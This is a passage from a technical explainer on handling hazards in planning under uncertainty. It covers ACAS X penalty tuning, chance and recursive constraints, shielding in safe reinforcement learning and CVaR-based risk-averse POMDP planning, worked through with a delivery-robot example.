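One notch is just before the collision. No manoeuvre can prevent the collision by then, so an alert would add its own penalty without reducing the collision penalty. This follows directly from the cost function, but it also depends heavily on how pilots are modelled. In the 2010 version, pilots always took five seconds to respond, so an alert in the last few seconds was useless by assumption. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that if some pilots might respond immediately, alerting may be worthwhile right up to the collision.

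Real pilots vary in how they respond. The same report cites monitoring data from the Boston area in which only 13% of responses were as prompt and strong as TCAS assumed, and 24% were in the wrong direction. ACAS X now uses a random response delay.

The other notch appears earlier in the encounter, when both aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude. Small random movements will determine whether the intruder ends up above or below. If the system waits, it can choose the right direction more reliably, or an alert may turn out to be unnecessary.

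A rule that considers only the current probability of a collision can miss the value of waiting. Suppose alerting now leaves a 20% chance of a collision, alerting one second from now is certain to prevent it, and never alerting is certain to result in one. A rule that compares alerting now with never alerting will alert now. Dynamic programming will wait, because it includes the later alert in the value of waiting.

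The delivery robot also waited under QMDP, but that was a mistake because its position stayed hidden however long it waited. Waiting is informative here because the intruder will drift up or down, and the sensors will show it.

### Why QMDP works here

QMDP does not account for information gathering, which Kochenderfer and colleagues accept because climbing or descending has a negligible effect on what the aircraft's sensors reveal. The sensors take measurements all the time, whatever the advisory, so ACAS X has no equivalent of the robot's Look action.

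This doesn't remove every error. The next measurement won't show the intruder's exact position, so a planner that assumes it will may wait slightly too long. The 2010 report suggests comparing QMDP with methods that plan over beliefs to see how much this matters.

The argument fails for an aircraft that has to turn to detect intruders. In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues studied drones with different sensors, including radar and infrared sensors that cover only 15 degrees above and below the nose and 110 degrees to each side. A manoeuvre can bring an intruder into this field of view or take it out. For these sensors, they used a solver that plans over beliefs. The drones still achieved a low risk of collision, but had to manoeuvre somewhat more to compensate for their limited field of view.

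### Several intruders at once

A table for two or three intruders would be far too large, so ACAS X applies the single-intruder table to each intruder separately. It scores each possible advisory by its worst expected result across the intruders, then chooses the advisory with the best score. If two intruders are equally close, one on each side, turning left and turning right may be equally bad, and the system may advise neither.

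Taking the worst result instead of the sum avoids counting the penalty for one alert several times, but it also leaves out every risk except the largest. Suppose one advisory leaves a 10% chance of a collision with each of two intruders, and another leaves a 12% chance with one and none with the other. The system chooses the first because 10% is less than 12%, even though the first has a 19% chance of at least one collision if the risks are independent. Encounters with several intruders are rare, which limits the harm from this approximation, but a robot in a crowded corridor would often face the same problem.

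### Tuning the penalties for pilots

By 2013 the designers had a logic that was safer than TCAS in simulation, but pilots would probably have hated it. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes fifteen months of work on the penalties, which produced nine versions of the logic.

The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. It also issued 54% more advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude, which pilots dislike because they have to fly towards the threat first. The early versions alerted less often than TCAS overall, but more of their alerts required pilots to climb or descend rather than just level off or limit vertical speed.

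After each version, the team compared its behaviour with that of TCAS and adjusted the penalties connected with any problems. They raised the general penalty for an alert and the penalty for a reversal. They also added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised one, so that the system would prefer gentler advice. Sometimes the statistics weren't enough, and they inspected hundreds of encounters individually.

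| Measure | Final version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 59% lower (1.48% against 3.60%) |
| Disruptive climb and descend alerts | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | About two-thirds fewer |
| Altitude crossings | 53% fewer |
| Strengthened advisories | 6% more |

The one measure that got worse did so because ACAS X starts with the least disruptive advice that should be safe and strengthens it if necessary, while TCAS often starts with a strong advisory and weakens it later.

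Holland and colleagues also report 59% fewer alerts in total, though they give 50% elsewhere in the paper. Either figure may somewhat overstate the reduction. The alert counts come from replaying more than 100,000 real encounters collected by a programme that monitors TCAS advisories. These readily include encounters in which TCAS alerted and ACAS X would not, but may leave out those in which only ACAS X would have alerted. The risk ratio doesn't have this problem, because it comes from millions of encounters generated from the radar-based model.

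Each round of tuning requires new simulations, so designers now also use surrogate models to predict the effects of changing the penalties without a full evaluation. Katz and colleagues add that preference elicitation can help infer how regulators, manufacturers and pilots want to balance safety against fewer alerts. The weights still come from people's judgements, but people don't have to specify a ratio themselves.

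Holland and colleagues made reversals rarer by raising the penalty for them. To stop the system from reversing repeatedly in one encounter, however, they gave up on tuning the penalty and made it infinite for every reversal after the first, so no probability of a collision, however high, can justify a second reversal.

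## Capping or forbidding hazards instead of pricing them

The infinite penalty for a second reversal in ACAS X amounts to a prohibition. Designers can also forbid a hazard directly, or set a maximum probability for it, without choosing a penalty.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, make two objections to large negative rewards. A large penalty usually makes the agent avoid the hazard, but the designer can't tell from the penalty how likely the hazard still is. They also think some hazards don't belong on the same scale as ordinary rewards. In a chemical plant, the reward would be the yield, and it seems wrong to subtract a penalty for an explosion from the yield when people could die.

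A designer can find out how likely a hazard is by simulating the finished policy, as the designers of ACAS X did when they varied the penalty for an alert. This is an indirect way to reach a stated level of safety, which Geibel and Wysotzki's method aims for from the start.

### A separate value for the hazard

Geibel and Wysotzki call hazard states "error states" and assume a run ends when the agent reaches one. The agent learns two values for each policy. V is the usual expected reward, with no penalty for the hazard. The risk ρ is the probability that the agent ever reaches an error state. A learning algorithm can estimate ρ like any other value, by counting 1 when a run ends in an error state and 0 when it doesn't. The designer chooses a limit ω, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest V among those with ρ at most ω.

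To find it, the algorithm maximizes ξV − ρ, where the weight ξ starts at zero. When ξ is zero, the agent ignores its rewards and learns the policy with the lowest hazard probability, which shows whether any policy can meet the limit ω. The algorithm then raises ξ step by step until the hazard probability exceeds ω.

In a small test, an agent had to reach one of two goals on a six-by-six grid with error states along two edges. Each move had a 21% chance of going in the wrong direction, and the limit ω was 0.13 for every starting square. The safest policy had an average value of 0.442. The policy with the highest reward had a value of 0.46, but it exceeded the limit from two starting squares. The algorithm stopped at a weight of 0.64, with a policy between these two that met the limit from every starting square.

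A larger test used a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller had to keep the outflow near 0.8 over 16 time steps while the inflow varied randomly, and the tank level had to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. With a 10% limit on the probability of leaving that range, the learned controller had a squared error of 0.020, compared with 0.048 for an earlier analytical method. But the learned controller received the tank level as an input, while the earlier method fixed all its actions in advance. When Geibel and Wysotzki trained a controller whose only inputs were the time and its own past actions, the error rose to 0.062, so observing the state accounted for much of the improvement.

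In a harder version, the concentrations of two chemicals also had to stay within set ranges. The lowest violation probability the algorithm reached was about 6%, so it could not have met a limit of 5%. An agent with a limit may have no permitted policy, whereas one with penalties always has a best action, even when every option is dangerous. A designer who sets a limit therefore also has to decide what the agent should do when no policy meets it. Minimizing the hazard probability is an obvious choice.

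### Limits on cost and limits on probability

There are two standard ways to add a limit to a POMDP. A constrained POMDP has a cost function as well as a reward function, and the agent maximizes its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost, calculated from the initial belief, at or below a limit ĉ. There can be several costs, each with its own limit, so the designer doesn't have to compare a fall with a wet floor. A chance constraint instead limits the hazard probability:

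P(the agent ever enters the hazard) ≤ Δ

The two limits are the same if the cost is undiscounted and equals 1 the first time the agent enters the hazard and 0 otherwise. With other costs, they can allow different policies. In the earlier comparison of quick and slow rescues, a limit of 0.06 on the expected number of steps spent fallen would allow only the policy with more falls, while a 2% limit on the probability of a fall would allow only the policy with fewer.

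*RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) presents a planner for chance constraints. The planner searches forward through possible actions and observations, discarding any branch whose hazard probability is too high even by an optimistic estimate. It finds the best deterministic policy for a fixed number of steps.

The optimism is a problem if the search has to stop early. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a limit of 2/3. The interrupted search chooses a plan with an estimated hazard probability of 1/4, but the true probability is 3/4, because the search hasn't yet explored the state where most of the danger lies. The paper's own planner, which solves the related problem of keeping the total reward above a threshold, starts with an estimated failure probability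 of 1 and lowers it only as its simulations find successful runs. If a robot has to act before its planner has finished, overestimating the danger seems much better than underestimating it.

Exact search is also impractical for large problems. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) trains neural networks to estimate values, suggest actions and predict the probability of failure, then uses them to guide a search. The designer specifies a target level of safety instead of balancing penalties.

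### The price behind a limit

A limit on the probability of a hazard implies a penalty for it. Let R(π) be the expected reward of a policy π, leaving out falls, and let P(π) be its probability of a fall. The designer wants the highest R(π) for which P(π) is at most Δ. The standard way to solve such a problem is to subtract a multiple λ of the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit:

R(π) − λ(P(π) − Δ)

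For a given λ, the term λΔ is the same for every policy, so the best policy maximizes R(π) − λP(π), the ordinary reward with a penalty of λ for a fall. Here λ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, and at the right value it equals the extra reward the agent could earn per unit of extra hazard probability.

Geibel and Wysotzki's weight works the same way. They note that if the agent discounts risk and rewards equally, a weight of ξ has the same effect as a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. The weight of 0.64 in the grid corresponds to a penalty of about 1.6. Their algorithm therefore searches for a penalty so that the designer doesn't have to choose one. If a plant manager sets a limit on explosions, that limit still implies a penalty for them in units of yield, although the manager may never see it.

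This table lists every plan for the delivery robot that is best at some severity. The last column includes the penalties for looking, detours and wet floors, but not for falls.

| Plan | Chance of a fall | Other penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Go at once | 5% | 0.90 |
| Look once, then go on "far" and detour on "near" | 0.5% | 2.53 |
| Look until "far" readings lead by two, but detour as soon as "near" readings lead | 0.055% | 3.59 |
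| Detour at once | 0 | 4.00 |

Suppose the designer limits the probability of a fall to 1%. Looking once gives a 0.5% chance of a fall, so the robot can take more risk to earn more reward. One way is to look again after a "near" reading and go ahead if the new reading is "far". This raises the chance of a fall to 0.95% and reduces the other penalties to 2.43. The robot can reduce them further by choosing at random between going at once and looking once. If it goes at once on one trip in nine, its chance of a fall is exactly 1%, and the other penalties average about 2.35.

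No single penalty would make the robot choose either of these plans. Looking again after a "near" reading is better than looking once only if the severity of a fall is below 22, and at those severities going at once is better than both. At a severity of about 36, going at once, looking once and every random mixture of the two have equal value, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to choose a ratio of one trip in nine.

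Chatterjee and Elgyütt's group warn that the best deterministic policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best randomized one. For the delivery robot, the difference is small, and the randomized plan would be awkward to defend after an accident because the designer would have to explain that the robot had a working sensor but chose at random whether to use it.

A limit also gives the agent no credit for being safer than it has to be. If a fall has a severity of 100, the total expected penalty is 3.03 for looking once and 3.35 for the random plan. The 1% limit leads to the worse plan because it implies a penalty of only 36 for a fall. A designer can catch this by calculating the multiplier, which is that implied penalty. For this robot, it is 36 for any limit between 0.5% and 5%, 239 for limits between 0.055% and 0.5%, and 742 for stricter limits.

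### When good luck pays for bad

A limit on expected cost can also lead an agent to enter danger knowingly. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover in a cave with two tunnels. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks damages the wheels, at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, and the limit on expected cost is 5.

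Suppose the rover plans to take tunnel A whatever the sensor shows. If the sensor detects rocks, the rover's belief that A is rocky rises to 0.8 and the expected cost is 8. If it detects none, the belief falls to 0.2 and the expected cost is 2. Each reading has probability 0.5, so the average cost is 5 and the plan satisfies the limit.

Ho and colleagues add rewards to a simplified version of the problem. Taking A regardless earns 12 and choosing B from the start earns 10, and both have an expected cost of 5. The best plan under the limit is therefore to take A. On half of its trips, the rover drives into a tunnel that it believes is 80% rocky, even though it could still choose B and stay within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

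Replanning doesn't solve the problem. If the rover replans after the bad reading, with the limit still at 5, it switches to tunnel B. But a rover that starts with A and then switches earns less on average than one that chooses B at the start.

The limit applies only once, at the initial belief, so whether the rover may take A after a bad reading depends on how much of the limit it would have used after a good one. A fixed penalty avoids this problem because the planner compares the reward and expected penalty of each tunnel at the current belief. With a low penalty, the rover might still enter a rocky tunnel, but it would make the same choice if it planned again.

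The delivery robot has the same problem under the 1% limit. If it reads "near" and then "far", its belief in near returns to 0.1, and going ahead would carry a 5% chance of a fall. The plan with a second look allows the robot to go ahead because the two readings occur in that order on only 9% of trips.

Ho and colleagues repair the problem by applying the limit again after every possible history h of actions and observations:

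W(h) + γ^t V_C(b) ≤ ĉ

W(h) is the expected cost so far, given what the agent has observed. V_C(b) is the expected cost from the current belief onwards, and t is the number of steps taken. After the rover detects rocks, W(h) is zero and the expected cost of tunnel A is 8, so A is no longer available. The best remaining plan is to take B from the start, which reduces the reward from 12 to 10.

For the delivery robot, the recursive limit rules out both the random plan and the plan with a second look. The best remaining plan is to look once. Compared with the random plan, looking once halves the probability of a fall and adds about 0.18 to the other penalties. In general, if any policy satisfies the recursive limits, there is a deterministic best policy, and a planner can find it by ordinary dynamic programming over the belief and the remaining allowance.

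The rover can still hit rocks, because when it detects none and the limit allows it to take A, there is a 20% chance that the sensor was wrong. The recursive limit applies to expected costs at each belief. Ho and colleagues argue that limiting the worst possible outcome would be too cautious when the agent can't see its state.

They compared the methods on five simulated problems. An ordinary planner used a single limit at the initial belief, with or without replanning at every step. In the table, a violation is a run in which the agent's remaining allowance became negative.

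| Problem | Single limit: violations | Single limit: reward | With replanning: violations | With replanning: reward | Recursive limits: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 6.12 | 10.00 |
| Tiger problem with a limit on listening | 75% | −1.69 | 14% | −2.98 | −5.75 |
| Collecting rocks, small map | 51% | 10.43 | 78% | 1.68 | 6.52 |
| Collecting rocks, larger map | 41% | 11.98 | 18% | 9.64 | 11.77 |
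| Three tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 31% | 1.22 | 1.03 |

The planner with recursive limits had no violations in any problem, partly because a violation is defined as exceeding those same limits. The ordinary planner's average cost never exceeded its single limit by more than about 4%, and in some problems it was well below, but a single limit does not prevent violations on individual runs.

The recursive limits reduced the reward by only 2% on the larger rock-collecting map, but by more than a third on the smaller map and in the three tunnels. Replanning with a single limit earned less than the recursive planner in three of the five problems. However, the recursive planner may never finish on some problems.

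### Forbidding a hazard outright

With a limit of zero, the agent may use only policies that never enter the hazard. The planner then needs to track only which states are possible, not how likely each one is.

*Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs*, by Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, illustrates this with a mining robot. The ore is of type 1 with probability 0.9 and type 2 otherwise. The reward for mining it successfully is 100, halved for each step of delay. The robot has a fast tool for each type, and using the wrong one ends in disaster. It also has a safe tool that works 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing. A sensor can identify the ore, but using it takes one step.

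Using the type 1 tool immediately gives the highest expected reward, 45, but carries a 10% chance of disaster. Using the sensor first guarantees a reward of 25. If the designer requires a reward of at least 5 in every outcome, the best policy is to try the safe tool twice and then use the sensor. This policy has an expected reward of 37 and never earns less than 6.25, so the guarantee reduces the expected reward by 8.

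The same actions would still be forbidden if the probability of type 2 were one in a million. Using the type 1 tool immediately would then have an expected reward of almost 50, but the robot would have to settle for 37. The main argument against outright prohibition is that an agent gives up just as much to avoid a remote possibility as to avoid a likely one.

Forbidding hazards helps an agent that learns by trial and error, which would ordinarily have to enter a hazard to discover the penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions before the agent can take them. The shield tracks every state the agent could be in. It allows an action only if, after every possible observation, the agent could still avoid the hazards with certainty and reach its goal with probability one.

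The shield's model must include every possible transition, but it doesn't need their probabilities. If the model includes impossible transitions, the shield may be too strict but will still prevent hazards. If the model omits a real transition, the guarantee fails.

Carr and colleagues tested shields on six grid problems, such as crossing a maze of traps or reaching a door without meeting a faster robot. The numbers below are averages across the six problems for one standard learning algorithm over 5,000 episodes. Each episode can have at most one violation.

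| Training | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Giving the agent the list of possible states without the shield helped it learn but did not make it safe. The shield also often sped up learning. In the maze, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps, so it rarely found the exit. With the shield, it couldn't crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps on average.

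A shield doesn't direct the agent towards its goal, though. In the problem with the faster robot, an agent choosing at random behind a shield reached the door only 8% of the time. The shield also made little difference to the agent's reward there, because many of the actions it blocked were very unlikely to lead to a collision.

A shield against falls would block Go for the delivery robot at every belief it can reach. The sensor can always be wrong, so even a hundred "far" readings in a row would not rule out the near state. However many times the robot looked, it could finish its trip only by taking Detour. If Detour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fall, the shield would have to block it too, and the robot could never finish.

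Outright prohibition is therefore most useful when the agent has a completely safe action or a sensor that can rule the hazard out. Treating very small probabilities as zero would make prohibition usable in more cases, but the agent would then ignore hazards that could still occur. Lemberg and Indelman (2025) make a similar point in *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models* about robots that discard unlikely interpretations of what they see. If a discarded interpretation turns out to be true, the robot has no way to assess the risk.

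### Learning to stay under a limit

A planner with a correct model can calculate whether a policy meets a chance constraint, but a learning agent has to estimate the hazard probability from data, and data on rare hazards is scarce.

In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) study how much data it takes to learn under a chance constraint when the agent can see its state but doesn't know the transition probabilities. The constraint requires the discounted total of a safety cost to stay within a budget with at least a set probability. They add the remaining budget to the state, which lets them calculate the probability of exceeding the budget with a Bellman equation. To be cautious, they use the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data. They can then use the same samples to check every candidate policy.

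The number of samples needed grows with 1/ε² and 1/ρ². Here ε is the acceptable loss of reward relative to the best policy whose violation probability is at least ρ below the limit, so ρ is a safety margin. Halving this margin quadruples the data needed for the safety check. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

They also describe a method that learns without a model and then tests its final policy on fresh simulated runs. For one constraint and 95% confidence, the test needs 2 ln(40)/ρ² runs, where ρ is the margin. Suppose the delivery robot looks once and falls on 0.5% of trips, and the designer wants to confirm that it meets a 1% limit. The margin is then 0.005, so the test needs about 295,000 runs. The formula works for any probability, whereas a statistical test designed for rare events would need only a few thousand runs. With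 a limit of one in a million, even that test would need tens of millions.

Lu and Yi tested their model-based method on a simulated power grid with a battery, under a chance constraint that kept the probability of overloads exceeding a set budget below 15%. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the method found the best permitted policy in all 60 trials. A limit on the expected overload, strict enough to guarantee the same 15%, yielded no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. Even with perfect knowledge of the grid, that limit gave a reward about 0.2% lower. The chance constraint therefore needed much less data here but improved the final reward very little.

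Meeting the data requirement is only part of the difficulty, because Lu and Yi assume that a planner can then solve the constrained problem and don't claim that it can do so quickly. A chance constraint also treats every breach of the cost limit alike, however large, whereas conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the costs of the worst cases.

In *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026) start with a spacecraft trajectory from a conventional optimizer and train a controller to correct it when conditions vary. To check a limit, they simulate many flights, sort the results from best to worst and test whether the one at the required percentile meets the limit. This works for any uncertainty they can simulate, and they applied it to an Earth-to-Mars transfer and a rocket landing.

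Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are empirical and depend on the simulator and the number of runs. With 100 runs and a 1% limit, their rule would accept a controller that failed at most once, and a controller with a true failure rate of 2% would pass about 40% of the time. Their method also penalizes violations of the limits during training, so the designer still has to make those penalties large enough to matter.

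## Giving the worst cases more weight

A planner that penalizes hazards still averages over all possible outcomes. Suppose the designer lowers the severity of a fall from 100 to 50 and the delivery robot can't look. Go then has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 50 + 0.18 × 5 = 3.4, while Detour has a penalty of 4. The robot therefore chooses Go and falls on 5% of its trips.

Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, argue that averaging over the belief can mask dangerous states, so the planner may pick an action that is safe on average but catastrophic in some of the states the agent could be in. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to ride in a self-driving car if told only that it does not crash on average. They warn that raising the penalty for crashing until the car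 behaves acceptably, which they call "cost function hacking", can lead to irrational behaviour.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. When α is 0.1, the worst tenth of trips with Go are the 5% that end in a fall, at a cost of 50, and another 5% that end on the wet floor, at a cost of 5. Their average cost is 27.5. Detour always costs 4, so the robot now takes the detour.

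The general formula for a random cost X is

CVaR_α(X) = min over w of { w + E[max(X − w, 0)] / α }

The best w is the cost at the edge of the worst fraction, called the value at risk. For Go, it is 5, and the formula gives 5 + (0.05 × 45)/0.1 = 27.5. The value at risk would still be 5 if a fall had a cost of a million, which is a good reason not to use it alone.

When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. When α is 0.05 or less, the CVaR of Go is 50, the value of its worst outcome. The robot chooses the detour at any α below 0.85.

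Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms for a sensible measure of risk. They imagine an agency that demands a deposit to cover whatever a robot may cost its owner. Under one axiom, the deposit for two robots together should not exceed the sum of their separate deposits. CVaR satisfies all six axioms, but so do the ordinary average and the pure worst case, so the axioms don't determine whether the robot should go ahead.

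### Counting the same risk twice

One reply to the complaint about averages is that if a severity of 50 already expresses how bad a fall is, a 5% chance of a fall should count for 5% of that.

Stefánsson and Bradley explain in *What Is Risk Aversion?* (2017) that in von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory, the value of an outcome comes from choices between gambles. A designer could ask what chance of a fall is as bad as taking the detour for sure. If the answer is 8% and the detour has a penalty of 4, the severity of a fall is 4/0.08 = 50, which already includes the designer's dislike of risk. If the robot then applies CVaR with α at 0.1, it will take the detour whenever the chance of a fall is above 0.8%, a tenth of the designer's own threshold.

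The reply is weaker when the severities don't already include an attitude to risk. Majumdar and Pavone, for example, assume that costs are in money. If 50 is a repair bill, CVaR can add the owner's attitude to risk without counting it twice.

Some philosophers also reject the standard theory. Stefánsson and Bradley describe the objection that two rational people could value every outcome alike, agree on the probabilities and still differ over which bets to accept. They also discuss a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Whatever values are assigned to the prizes, these two choices can't both maximize the average value. A score that puts 90% of its weight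 on the average of the worst tenth of outcomes and 10% on the overall average favors both choices.

Even when costs are measured in money, CVaR for each trip may be the wrong measure. Over 10,000 independent trips, going ahead costs the owner about 34,000 in total, and the detour costs 40,000. Even in the worst tenth of cases, the total for going ahead averages only about 36,000. An owner who applied CVaR to the total would choose Go, while a robot that applied it to each trip would choose Detour every time. Applying CVaR to each trip is better when other trips can't make up for the harm, as when a robot injures someone.

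So CVaR seems most useful when the severities measure damage and a single bad trip matters in itself. Adding it to penalties like those in ACAS X would be a mistake, because the designers had already adjusted those penalties until the system's risks were acceptable.

### Three places to apply CVaR

An agent that acts over many steps can apply CVaR at different points, and Pariente and Indelman distinguish three.

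The agent can apply it to the total cost of the trip, as in the calculation that gave 27.5. This protects against a bad trip, whatever the cause. There is no Bellman equation over beliefs alone, because whether a trip is among the worst tenth depends partly on the costs so far. The formula for CVaR suggests a way round this. Fix w, leave out discounting, and let y be what remains of w after the costs so far. Then

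F(b,y) = minₐ E[F(b', y − c)], with F = max(−y, 0) at the end

V(b) = min over w of { w + F(b,w)/α }

Here c is the cost of the current step. The equation assumes that the agent observes its costs. If it doesn't, it has to keep a joint probability distribution over the hidden state and the accumulated cost, as Bäuerle and Rieder show in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2015) for a related class of problems.

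In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed a shortcut that gives each state its own risk level, which changes from step to step. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that this shortcut can choose the wrong action. In one example, it chooses an action whose CVaR return it estimates at 100 but is actually 0, when another action would give 50. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that the difficulty is partly unavoidable, because in some problems no single policy is best for every starting risk level.

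Another option, iterated CVaR, applies the measure to the next belief:

Q(b,a) = c(b,a) + γ CVaR_α[V(b')]

Here c(b,a) is the average immediate cost. This protects against bad news, meaning observations that leave the agent with a bad belief.

Pariente and Indelman's own proposal applies CVaR to the immediate cost over the current belief:

Q(b,a) = CVaR_α[c(s,a)] + γ E[V(b')], with s drawn from b

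This protects against being in a dangerous state now. The rest of the equation is unchanged, so any standard planner can use it with a change to the cost calculation.

For the robot, this gives Go a figure of 25 instead of 27.5. Go has an average cost of 25 near the stairs and 1 far from them, and the near state makes up exactly the worst tenth of the belief. The figure of 25 includes the half of trips near the stairs that end without a fall. The figure of 27.5 is based on the worst outcomes as well as the worst states, so it replaces those trips with slides on the wet floor.

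The table shows what happens when the robot can look again, with a severity of 50 and α at 0.1.

| Measure | Go | Look once, then Go on "far" and Detour on "near" | Detour | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 3.4 | 2.8 | 4 | Look once |
| CVaR of the total cost | 27.5 | 8.3 | 4 | Detour at once |
| CVaR of the next belief | 3.4 | 5 | 4 | Go at once |
| CVaR over the current belief | 25 | 4.9 | 4 | Look until "far" readings lead by two (3.9) |

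With CVaR of the next belief, the robot falls on 5% of its trips, while an ordinary planner would look first and fall on 0.5%. The equation still averages the immediate penalties for Go, and it makes looking seem pointless because the worst tenth of readings are all "near" and lead to a detour. The result depends on when the fall penalty applies. If the designer applied it one step later, after the robot had noticed the fall, the figure for Go would be 25.9 (0.9 for the wet floor now and 25 for the worst tenth of next beliefs), and the robot would take the detour.

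While the belief in near is below α, taking CVaR over the current belief multiplies the extra cost of being near the stairs by 1/α. The robot then behaves exactly as if it were using ordinary averages with the severity of a fall raised from 50 to 482. Once that belief passes α, the CVaR stays at 25, whether the belief is 0.1 or 0.9.

This version can also reward the robot for looking when doing so doesn't prevent any falls. If the robot looks once and then goes ahead whatever the sensor reads, it falls as often as before. But its expected penalty, including the penalty for looking, drops from 25 to about 8.7, because most readings are "far" and leave it believing that a fall is less likely. A robot with no detour available would therefore look even though looking couldn't help it avoid a fall. Other rewards that depend on the belief can cause the same problem.

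Pariente and Indelman say that the earlier versions do not address the danger within the current belief. For CVaR of the total, this is true only because their formula adds up costs that the planner has already averaged over the belief, which would give Go a figure of 3.4. CVaR of the actual costs, as in the table, does include the danger.

### How estimation errors grow

Online planners estimate these values by sampling possible futures, and the choice of version strongly affects the guaranteed accuracy. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, prove an error bound for CVaR of the next belief. With T steps left and n sampled beliefs per action, one side of it is proportional to

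Σₖ (T − k)/αᵏ × 1/√(αn), for k from 0 to T − 1

CVaR can multiply an error in the next value by 1/α, and the iterated version does this at every step. Over ten steps with α at 0.1, the resulting factors add up to about 1.2 billion. For CVaR over the current belief, the corresponding total over T steps is T(T + 1)/2, which is 55 for ten steps and doesn't depend on α. These are worst-case guarantees, and planners usually do much better.

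The bound for the current belief assumes that the planner's list of sampled states is the true belief. Replacing the true belief with this list adds another error, which includes a factor of 1/α. For the guarantee to hold, the number of sampled states must grow roughly with 1/α².

For CVaR of the total cost, a planner can simulate whole trips under a fixed policy. To keep the same limit on how far it underestimates the risk, the number of trips has to grow in proportion to 1/α. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, speed this up with a simpler sensor model. Let ε be the difference between the two models, summed over the steps of the trip. The true CVaR is then at most

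(1 − ε/α) × CVaR at level α − ε under the simpler model + (ε/α) × the highest possible total

This bound is informative only while ε is below α. The method is therefore harder to use for longer trips, which tend to raise ε, and for more cautious designers, who choose a smaller α.

### Tests of the three versions

Pariente and Indelman tested CVaR over the current belief on four simulated tasks, with α at 0.1 and 500 runs for each planner. They modified two standard planners, POMCPOW and PFT-DPW, and gave each version four seconds per step. The table gives the average number of dangerous encounters per run for POMCPOW.

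| Task | Ordinary average | CVaR of the next belief | CVaR over the current belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating with poor sensing in the dark | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Pushing an object past an obstacle | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| Chasing an opponent (laser tag) | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Avoiding ghosts (Pac-Man) | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

With PFT-DPW, the current-belief version had the fewest dangerous encounters in all four tasks. The caution made success less likely in the pushing task, where the current-belief version of POMCPOW reached the goal in 33% of runs, compared with 64% for the ordinary planner and 71% for the next-belief version.

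The researchers tuned every planner to do well on the current-belief measure, which favours their method. They also write that this method achieved the best CVaR of the total return in every task. With POMCPOW, however, the next-belief version did better in three of the four tasks, but only by a tiny margin in laser tag.

The laser tag result depends on the reward, which makes it less dramatic than it looks. Each step in a danger area gained 10 with probability 0.9 and lost 90 with probability 0.1, for an average of zero. This gave the ordinary planner no incentive to stay away, and its average return was no worse than the cautious version's. If the designer meant the loss of 90 to express how bad the danger was, the ordinary planner behaved as specified. The test also departs from the formula above. An average cost for each state would hide this danger too, so the planner has to draw a random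 penalty for each sampled state.

The paper on CVaR of the next belief reports tests on laser tag and navigation in the dark, with 200 runs per planner and α set to 0.1. Optimizing iterated CVaR reduced its value by 17% and 35% with POMCPOW, and by 37% and 51% with PFT-DPW. These figures show that the planners improved the measure they were optimizing, but the paper doesn't report collisions.

The tests of the simpler sensor model compared a safe sequence of actions with a dangerous one in three tasks, with α at 0.5. The bounds separated the two sequences in all three. The calculation was about 21 times as fast in the navigation task, 9 times in laser tag and 8 times in the pushing task. In laser tag, ε was about 0.52, which is above α, so the bounds were the lowest and highest totals among the simulated trips. By the paper's formula, each of those bounds is guaranteed to hold with a probability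 of only about 45%.

### Exponential utility, cost budgets and the pure worst case

Exponential utility is an older way to give bad outcomes extra weight. The agent minimizes

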